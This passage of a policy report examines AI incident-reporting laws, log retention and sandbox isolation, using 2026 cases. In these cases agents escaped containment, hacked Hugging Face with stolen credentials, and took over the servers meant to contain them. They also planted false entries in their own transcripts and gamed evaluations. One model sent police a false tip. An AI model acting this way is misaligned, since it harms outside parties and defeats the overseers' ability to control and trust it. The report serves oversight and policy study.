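The July hack fits both descriptions. The events of 26 June, when agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's package server, might also fit, although OpenAI could have argued that a compromised internal server did not suggest critical harm. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a very similar list. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the hack, and the similarity lends his claim some support.

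Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing New York's bill with nearly the exact wording of SB 53, and legislators then negotiated some stricter terms back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. A legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), singles out the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law. The final version kept that deadline but dropped the bill's broader criteria for which incidents must be reported. In a case like OpenAI's, the broader criteria would have been more useful than the short deadline.

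### The European duty

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code allows two days to report infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. Serious cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. The duty to report also applies when a developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach.

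The hack of Hugging Face looks like such a breach. There would be little reason for the code to set a separate deadline for cyberattacks if they rarely counted. OpenAI could still object that the Act's own definition does not mention cybersecurity, and that copying four private code repositories is not serious harm to property.

A bigger obstacle is that most of the agents were running an internal research model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU duties apply once a model is placed on the market, and this one never was. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, and its reporting commitment covers a model's whole life. If Sol was on sale in the EU, OpenAI probably had to report Sol's part in the hack. The report would have had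 to include the chain of events, which would have been hard to describe without mentioning the research model.

OpenAI found the stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, so the five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. The Commission could not yet have punished a missed deadline, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities. Since the code does not require publication, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office was among them.

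Another case may test the European rules more directly. In September, Mission Local cited a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

### When the clock starts

Even if a law had clearly covered OpenAI's failures, the deadline would have depended on which event started the reporting period. Some staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May. The table uses 26 May for that observation, the date of the first known access.

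| Event that starts the clock | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: staff observe forbidden internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: responders trace an alert to the hacking test | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 19 July: alert that leads OpenAI to stop the runs | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |

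California's 15-day deadline falls on 3 August if counted from 19 July, three weeks after the intrusion ended, and on 10 June if counted from 26 May, a month before it began. Moving the start from 19 July to 26 May makes the report due 54 days earlier, while cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours makes it due 12 days earlier. With a short deadline counted from 19 July, the state would also have learned almost nothing new, because OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

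The length of a reporting deadline matters more when the reporting period starts close to the harm. If the period started on 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would fall before the agents reached Hugging Face, and a 15-day deadline would fall in the middle of the attack.

A reporting deadline, however short, starts only when an event meets the law's trigger, so a law that covers only injuries requires no report until someone is hurt. By late May, agents had got around network restrictions and used credentials they found online, but they had injured nobody and done no known large-scale damage. None of California's clauses clearly covers those events.

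The laws also leave unclear whose knowledge starts the reporting period. In California it starts when the developer "discovers" an incident, but the law doesn't say who in the company must discover it. In New York and Illinois it starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder for a company to delay by never reaching a formal conclusion. But those facts may not reach everyone in a company at once. In May, OpenAI's internal team had many of the facts and its incident leaders did not. Legislators could settle this by starting the period when any employee responsible for managing these risks learns the facts. SB 53 already defines such "covered employees" to protect them as whistleblowers.

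Filing a report on 10 June might not have prevented the hack. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to halt a test, and the office's staff might not have seen the danger. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and decide whether it qualified as a reportable incident, which could have alerted the leaders who never heard about the problem.

### Changes sought since July

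On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. He wants them to publish the agents' traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publishing the traces would have exposed the gaps in OpenAI's first account much sooner. Full traces can also contain working attack methods, stolen passwords and other people's private data, so a company would have to edit them heavily, and readers would have to trust the editing. None of the four regimes requires publication. OpenAI published a written account instead of the traces and let a few outside researchers read transcripts.

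OpenAI made its own request on 21 August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it asked for SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face without proof of injury. It might not cover the takeover of the package server, one of the best warnings, because OpenAI owned the server.

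*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company. He argues that monitoring costs would burden smaller developers and protect established ones, but accepts that the safeguards may still be necessary. His objection is weaker if the new duties keep SB 53's thresholds, since few small companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

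The request arrived in the last days of California's legislative session, and Mission Local's September article still describes the law with its original limits. Newsom's office says SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change, but its required annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Legislators will probably have to change the definition of a critical safety incident separately.

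The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations into what caused the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts.

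There is a strong case for looking at training, because OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. In one case, an agent used a flaw to read the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received the reward. California's short form would not have covered these rewards.

METR got part of what it wanted. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate only events between 26 June and 13 July, and the researchers agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. No law in the table guarantees outside investigators this access. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but the auditors will check compliance with the law's framework and transparency rules and need not investigate why a particular agent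 misbehaved.

State lawmakers have focused on the pace of development. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three state laws, called on companies on 4 September to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework with independent verification. The proposal has no legal force and would not change any reporting duty.

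For now, governments are mostly seeking information through investigations. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents. These demands can yield far more than a one-page report, but they came after the harm.

### Near misses and the example of aviation

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The accident led the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to create a confidential reporting programme. NASA took over the reports in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences.

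A pilot or air traffic controller who has made or seen a mistake can report it to NASA. NASA's analysts remove anything that identifies the reporter, warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards, and add the report to a public database. The FAA cannot use these reports to punish anyone, unless they involve an accident or a crime. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The system has collected more than two million reports.

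US aviation combines voluntary reporting with mandatory reporting. Operators must immediately notify accident investigators of certain events, including a flight control failure or an in-flight fire, even if nobody is hurt. An equivalent rule for AI would list technical failures, such as an agent reaching a forbidden network or taking over the server meant to contain it. The EU code covers near misses only as background information in reports of serious incidents.

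Companies have reason to fear the legal consequences of reporting near misses. None of the three state laws gives immunity to companies that report, and Illinois sends reports to the Attorney General, who sues for penalties. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. NASA's independence from the regulator is the part of the aviation model most worth copying. Any immunity should exclude deliberate violations, as it does for pilots. Otherwise, a company could knowingly run unsafe tests and escape punishment by reporting them.

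Reports could also leak. Most aviation reports are safe to publish once the pilot's name is removed, but an AI report may be dangerous because it describes the method an agent used. An early report could identify the control that failed and the systems affected, and leave out the method until someone has fixed the flaw. AI reports would also be harder to keep anonymous. NASA receives reports from a vast number of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so many readers could guess which one had written a detailed report.

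The number of incident reports depends heavily on what developers are required to report. Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts flagged millions for review, far more than any agency could read, but identified only four serious incidents. A duty to report unauthorised action against real outside systems would therefore produce a manageable number of reports, at least from Anthropic. Smaller breaches could go into periodic summaries, and the EU code already lets developers combine similar incidents in one report.

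Concealment is a more troublesome risk, because a company that searches its old transcripts may find something it has to report, and it can avoid this by not searching. Heavier fines for late reports could make this worse if they apply to incidents a company finds through its own search. Legislators could require regular searches and give some protection to companies that promptly report the results. This would not produce a reliable failure rate, because nobody knows how many events go unreported. NASA gives the same warning about its own voluntary reports.

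Near-miss reporting would help most if warnings reached the people running similar tests. Anthropic, for example, could have warned AISI in July. But even a 72-hour deadline, counted from 24 July, would have let Anthropic wait until two days after AISI's tests began. California's law provides for sharing incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention other developers or foreign evaluators.

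## Which logs to keep, for how long and in whose hands

Anthropic found its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, they would have been gone by early March, and it might never have found the incident. Reports to regulators and outside investigations both depend on records that someone decided to make and keep months before anyone knew they would matter.

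### Records and the questions they answer

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked out which records an investigator would need to tell apart the possible causes of an incident. They sort causes into system factors (such as flawed training data or faulty code around the model), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page) and cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks, misreads or misjudges something.

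One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices did not explain why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's request, or it may have recognised the difference and obeyed anyway. Each problem would need a different fix. An investigator would need the prompts and the model's written reasoning to tell which occurred, though this reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

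The table lists the main records and what each contributed, or could have contributed, in the failures of 2026.

| Record | Question it answers | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, with written reasoning | What was the agent trying to do, and what did it know? | Many OpenAI agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task |
| Tool calls and results, with times | What did the agent do, and in what order? | OpenAI's transcripts lacked times for single actions, so outsiders had to estimate them |
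| Network records | Which systems did the agent contact? | An alert about network scanning led OpenAI's staff to the hacking test on 27 June |
| Identity records | Which account or password did it use? | Unusual account activity set off the alert of 19 July |
| Model version and settings | Which model acted, and can anyone run it again? | Anthropic reran its models from points in the transcripts |
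| Environment settings | What could the agent reach in fact? | Anthropic's prompts ruled out internet access, but the connection was open |
| Staff decisions | Who knew, what did they decide, and why? | OpenAI has not explained why the run continued after 27 June |

Ezell and colleagues cover most of these, but they omit staff decisions and network records kept independently of the agent, both of which turned out to be important. In one of Anthropic's tests, the prompt said there was no internet access. A transcript would contain that statement, but only the environment's settings or network records could prove it wrong. Identity records are less useful when agents share a password, as OpenAI's did, because a login then identifies only the account, and an investigator has to match actions to transcripts some other way.

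Under the framework, an incident report should contain the exact model and system version, a description of the tools and a redacted log. The developer should keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers, and give them to investigators on request. It should also keep a record of changes to each version, so investigators can check whether an update introduced the fault. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators secure access to the model itself, because they may need to rerun it under the same conditions.

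A long retention period only helps if the record was made in the first place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting for internal use that turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests. About 50,000 outside contractors had access under this setting. Anthropic could still review what they had written because it had the raw transcripts and ran a Claude model over every human message. That is a good reason to keep raw transcripts as well as the alerts a filter produces.

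### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, found out how much an outsider can learn from such records. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August. For the early visits it supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents whose part in the attack didn't show those signs. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

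To check for gaps, the researchers tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to the agent actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. Some sandboxes had restarted and lost recent history, and some transcripts broke off early. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. The restarts explain at least part of the loss, but a record should not depend so heavily on a sandbox that a restart can erase it.

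OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing to reconstruct the missing times, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The missing model was a bigger problem, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and said that even its own researchers could not use it. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented the kind of replay that later led Anthropic to revise its explanation of its own incidents.

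The researchers could not have read all the transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious. The researchers did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer might have made different mistakes, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read confidential transcripts.

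OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The parties agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the researchers to thirty verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, though their private report had more than 100. The researchers kept the right to say whether a redaction had removed something important, and said that none had, except where noted in the text.

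Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. They praise its staff for answering questions and sharing more data on request, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. They also admit a conflict of interest, because METR relies on good relations with developers and they knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. That concern affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

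Critics reply that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation chooses the period, controls the data, can delete text and decides whether to invite the same people again. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if a plane manufacturer limited a crash inquiry in this way. The US National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers take part in crash investigations because it needs their expertise, but the board decides what to investigate and writes the report.

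The critics are right about the arrangement, but that doesn't make the findings wrong. Many of the findings embarrass OpenAI, and the researchers were unusually frank about the weaknesses of their evidence. The bigger problem is the questions that no outsider got to ask. Similar terms may matter again at Anthropic, which has agreed to work with METR on a review of its own incidents. In a follow-up letter on behalf of members of Congress, Rep. Casar's office asks whether Anthropic will publish METR's findings in full.

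### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

Agents had planted false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These entries were small and obvious, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler ones, so an investigator cannot assume that a transcript is accurate.

The basic protection is to send each log entry out of the sandbox immediately, to a store that accepts new entries but no changes. The agent's environment should hold no password for that store. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out. Hourly copies sent elsewhere would have given them something to compare the messages with.

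An operator can also make later changes detectable with a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The logging system computes the fingerprint of entry *n* as *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*). Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every fingerprint that follows. The operator can send the latest fingerprint to an outside body each day without revealing the log's contents. Neither an agent nor an employee can then rewrite earlier entries without creating a mismatch.

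This method can prove only that an entry has not changed since the system recorded it. If the entry was false from the start, the fingerprints will still match. To detect a false entry, the investigator needs a second record from a source the agent did not control.

A comparison of this kind revealed the link between OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, besides the matching credentials, Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account that the agents had used for storage. To hide the connection, the agents would have had to alter both companies' records consistently.

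Routine checks could use quite small samples. Suppose that 7% of transcripts contain a false entry that an automatic comparison with network and host records would reveal. A random sample of 42 transcripts then has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.93⁴² ≈ 0.95). The operator would still have to find the other false entries, and the check would miss any falsification that left no trace in the comparison records.

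### Why 30 days is too short

OpenAI's 19 July alert came 72 days after the 8 May training run in which an agent tried to reach the internet through the package server.

In a much less dramatic case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) adds that the notification email went to the police department's spam folder, and that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. If that date is right, the lag between the tip and its discovery was again 72 days.

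The time left to order preservation is the retention period minus the detection lag.

| Retention period | Deletion of the 8 May record | Deletion of the 18 July record | Time left after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 June | 17 August | None; both gone 42 days before detection |
| 90 days | 6 August | 16 October | 18 days |
| 180 days | 4 November | 14 January 2027 | 108 days |

Eighteen days is enough time to preserve the records if someone knows at once which ones matter, but that is unlikely in a complicated case. OpenAI was still giving outside researchers new transcripts on 15 August and published its technical report on 26 August. A 90-day rule would have deleted the 8 May record before either date unless someone had ordered it kept. OpenAI dates the first file that an agent wrote to the package server to 20 April, exactly 90 days before the alert, so the same rule would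 have left no time to preserve records from that day.

Even the 180-day retention period would have ended before Anthropic discovered its January incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* dates the discovery to August, at least 182 days after the incident (counting from 31 January to 1 August).

These lags are probably biased short, because a company can discover an old incident in its logs only if it still has them. A developer that deletes everything after 30 days will never find a 72-day lag in its own transcripts, so its detection record may look excellent. Regulators should therefore be wary of basing retention periods on the lags that companies report.

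An automatic hold makes log retention less dependent on a fixed period. After a serious alert, the system stops deleting records from the affected run, earlier runs and any service they shared. OpenAI did part of this on 5 July when it preserved the package server's storage, so investigators could still study the old message board after the rebuild.

### What existing rules require

No rule in force in December 2026 sets a retention period for the transcripts of agents in training or testing. The closest rules apply to other settings.

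| Rule | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Documentation of serious incidents | At least five years |
| US federal memorandum M-21-31 (2021) | Most system logs of federal agencies | 12 months ready to search, then 18 months in cheaper storage |
| US federal memorandum M-21-31 (2021) | Full copies of network traffic | 72 hours |
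| US aviation rules | Cockpit sound | Last two hours, moving to 25 |

The EU's six-month rule would have covered none of the 2026 failures, although it looks like the closest match. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, a company could comply with a log of events that left out the model's reasoning.

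The code of practice sets a much longer retention period, but only for documents about an incident that someone has already recognised, so it doesn't protect the transcript of an incident that nobody has noticed. California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It requires large developers to keep for five years the unredacted versions of documents they publish with redactions, but sets no retention period for an agent's logs.

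The White House budget office wrote the federal memorandum after the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers entered government networks through a software update and went unnoticed for most of 2020. It is a better precedent than the EU rule because it addressed a detection lag of many months. Thirty months would cover every lag known from 2026 with time to spare. But the memorandum binds federal agencies, not the companies that train models.

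Cockpit voice recorders keep only the most recent sound and record over the rest. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the recorder in time, and it recorded over the sound of the emergency. A US law passed that year requires recorders to keep 25 hours of sound, as Europe already does for new large airliners. Such short periods can work because people usually notice an air accident immediately. An agent's failure may leave no visible damage, so developers should keep agent logs for longer, while protecting them as cockpit recorders are protected and accepting the same duty to hand them to investigators.

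Technical standards may eventually make logs easier to compare. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and European standards bodies have been working on a version to support the AI Act. The draft's stated scope covers what a logging system should be able to do and how to structure the entries. A common structure would have spared Wijk and colleagues some of their reconstruction work. Legislators still have to decide how long companies must keep the logs.

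### Privacy, secrets, cost and leaks

Customers have the strongest argument against long retention, because their sessions can contain medical questions, business plans and other people's names. EU data protection law also forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers the option of having nothing stored by default. The framework supports an initial retention period that the developer can extend if an investigation requires it.

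Internal tests raise fewer of these concerns, because the developer usually writes the tasks and owns the systems. Long retention is therefore easiest to justify for logs from training and testing, where nearly all the known failures of 2026 happened. Those logs can still contain private data that agents took from outsiders, and its owners can reasonably ask for its removal. A developer could isolate the data or replace it with fingerprints once investigators no longer need the original.

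Trade secrets are a better reason to restrict publishing logs than to restrict keeping them. OpenAI redacted figures about how it runs its tests, but let the researchers read unredacted transcripts. US law treats cockpit recordings similarly. Accident investigators hear the whole recording and may publish a transcript of the relevant parts, but may not release the audio.

Storing text costs very little. OpenAI's transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. At ten million tokens each, or roughly 40 megabytes, 1,300 transcripts would take up about 52 gigabytes, which costs a dollar or two a month to store at typical cloud prices. Analysing them took about $400,000 of computing. Full network traffic and copies of disks are far bulkier, which is presumably why the federal memorandum specifies only 72 hours of traffic. A developer could keep the traffic and disk copies briefly and a summary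 of connections for longer.

Leaks are the more serious objection, because a large archive is worth stealing. The AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page lists a 2025 case in which share links from several chatbots exposed more than 100,000 conversations to search engines, reportedly including access keys and personal details. Users had chosen to share those chats, so the case is weak evidence about the security of stored logs, but it shows how sensitive such records can be. Records of hacking tests are more dangerous to leak, since they may contain working attack methods. Later agents can also misuse what earlier ones leave behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI research model found secret keys from earlier activity on the package server and used them to regain administrator access.

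Developers need to encrypt old logs, remove live credentials from them and keep the archive away from any system that agents use. If a regulator collected every company's transcripts, attackers would have a single, very attractive target. It would be safer to leave the logs with the developer, lodge daily cryptographic fingerprints of them with an outside body, and give investigators a legal right to read the originals and to order their preservation. The fingerprints would reveal later changes to the logs but not events the developer never recorded, so auditors would also have to check that the logging works.

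### Longer retention for which agents

Log retention could be tied to capability, as developers' safety levels were, but a rule based on capability alone might have given the shortest retention to the cases that needed the longest. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the false police tip came from Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's line of small models. OpenAI's far more capable agents set off alerts sooner after their worst actions, partly because they did so much. The reasons for keeping more capable agents' logs longer are that these agents could do more harm and may be better at hiding what they do, so investigators might need to look further back.

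An agent's access is a better basis for setting the retention period. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer retention when agents help with financial decisions, can spend money through a user's account or encounter material about weapons. The same reasoning suggests keeping logs for at least 12 months for any agent in training or testing that can reach a network, directly or through a shared service. Anthropic's January incident was at most 242 days old when the company found it, so a 12-month minimum would have left at least 123 days to preserve the evidence. For models above a high capability threshold, or for tests with safeguards switched off, the period could rise to the 30 months that the federal memorandum set for agencies. Capability could also determine how much detail to record.

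Setting a retention period is harder for ordinary customer sessions, because a 30-day limit protects privacy but would erase the transcript of an agent that sent a false tip to the police. A developer could delete the conversation after 30 days and keep a sparser record for a year, with the model version, the sites contacted and the times the agent submitted a form. If the police complained after 72 days, the developer could at least confirm that its agent had sent the tip.

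## How developers and evaluators rewrote their isolation rules after July 2026

OpenAI's 2025 framework had listed isolation measures mostly as examples. In August 2026, the company required several of them for particular models and kinds of work. Anthropic removed live internet access from its internal evaluations, and AISI changed the environment in which it tests dangerous capabilities.

### OpenAI's requirements of August

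Immediately after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then checked each workload, such as a training run or a test, before letting it resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release.

Tests of Astra, then an upcoming model, led to further pauses. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out on 7 August that Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

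The table combines the rules that OpenAI published on 18 August with the plan in its technical report of 26 August.

| Model or work | Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Models of GPT-5.6 Sol capability or above | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools | Depends on the work |
| Astra | All use with tools | Strictest safeguards |
| Hacking tests and other cyber work | Depends on the model | Strictest safeguards, whatever the model |
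| High-risk work or untrusted code | Depends on the model | Virtual machine, two independent network layers, no direct or indirect internet access; a store of cached web content for specific tasks |
| Other research work | Depends on the model | Approved destinations only; live web pages case by case |

The isolation rules respond closely to what went wrong in July. On 9 July, two OpenAI agents running in containers separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their container. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent's attempt to reach the internet, so it took an indirect route through the package server. OpenAI now forbids indirect routes for high-risk work and requires one network barrier at the sandbox and another in the wider cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing shared services, and preventing workloads from changing their own network rules.

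Small detectors monitor the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

Astra may be harder to monitor than its predecessors. Fortune (2026) described reports that it uses a more efficient design in which part of its reasoning is not in natural language. If so, OpenAI's broadest monitoring rule applies to a model whose reasoning its staff can only partly read. The detectors of internal activity may partly compensate, but a person cannot check their output as easily as a written plan.

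### When staff must stop a run

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing but let the run continue, whereas under the new rule a correct alert would be a reason to stop. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and the rule would have required a pause about five hours sooner. However, general security tools raised both alerts, and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its new monitoring of models, so it might not cover such alerts. Applying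 the rule to severe alerts from any source would be safer.

Even if everyone keeps to the limits, an agent could keep running for an hour after a monitor flags a concern before it is paused. That is short compared with the days the agents spent attacking Hugging Face, but Claude Mythos 5's harmful package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, so some actions need to be blocked automatically.

False alarms will give managers a reason to weaken the rule. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly raises a severe alert in one run in 10,000. Staff would receive ten false alerts a day. If they resolved eight in time, they would still pause two harmless workloads a day. Managers might then be tempted to define a "critical security boundary" more narrowly, which would reduce pauses without making the agents safer.

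The rule also depends on people responding to pages. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded, and tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

### Who decides that a model has reached a class

OpenAI makes this decision itself. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the leadership's choice of safeguards, but no outside body has to agree.

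A model meets the written definition of the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Evaluators still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which are well defended enough. OpenAI applied the stricter rules to Astra on preliminary evidence. It later concluded that Astra met the threshold, after the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

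"Sol capability" is vaguer because the August rules include no test for it. METR (2026) had tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

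An evaluator measuring how useful a model is should probably count a solution that gets around the test environment as a failure. For choosing an isolation level, it makes more sense to count it as a success, since the isolation has to withstand that ability, so a single capability score can't serve both purposes well.

OpenAI's staff also decide which work is high-risk and which other work may fetch live web pages. These decisions could matter more than the model's class. The August monitoring rule would not cover a model slightly below Sol, although an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had already attacked real systems in January. OpenAI's isolation rule covers such cases better because it applies the strictest safeguards to cyber work by any model.

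### The September escape and the October restart

On 20 September, less than five weeks after OpenAI published its new rules, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in a network filter. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch also failed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the escape to a configuration error that gave the model limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

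Either the new controls did not yet cover that environment, or they did and nobody had caught the error. In both cases, checking that every environment met the requirement was harder than writing it.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed this training. By then it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had also used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists three kinds of finding: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks meant to be isolated.

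These findings are good evidence that the search was serious, and OpenAI could repair what it found. They are much weaker evidence of how many flaws remain. One way to estimate that number is to have two teams search the same sandbox independently. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, the other finds twelve, and six appear on both lists. The first team found half of the flaws on the second team's list, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving roughly four. But two teams of agents running the same model would tend to miss the same flaws, so their lists would overlap more and the estimate of what remained would be too low.

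By November, OpenAI had moved towards rules that depend less on capability. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that OpenAI trains models in environments with no internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research work, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That fixes a weakness exposed in September, but staff may take an hour to receive an alert and decide whether to give the order, so the automatic stop, which needs no decision, is more valuable.

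EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors all internal model use that involves tools. If this includes models below Sol, the capability threshold for monitoring no longer matters much inside the company, and staff no longer have to argue about which models have crossed it.

### The model, the task or the connection

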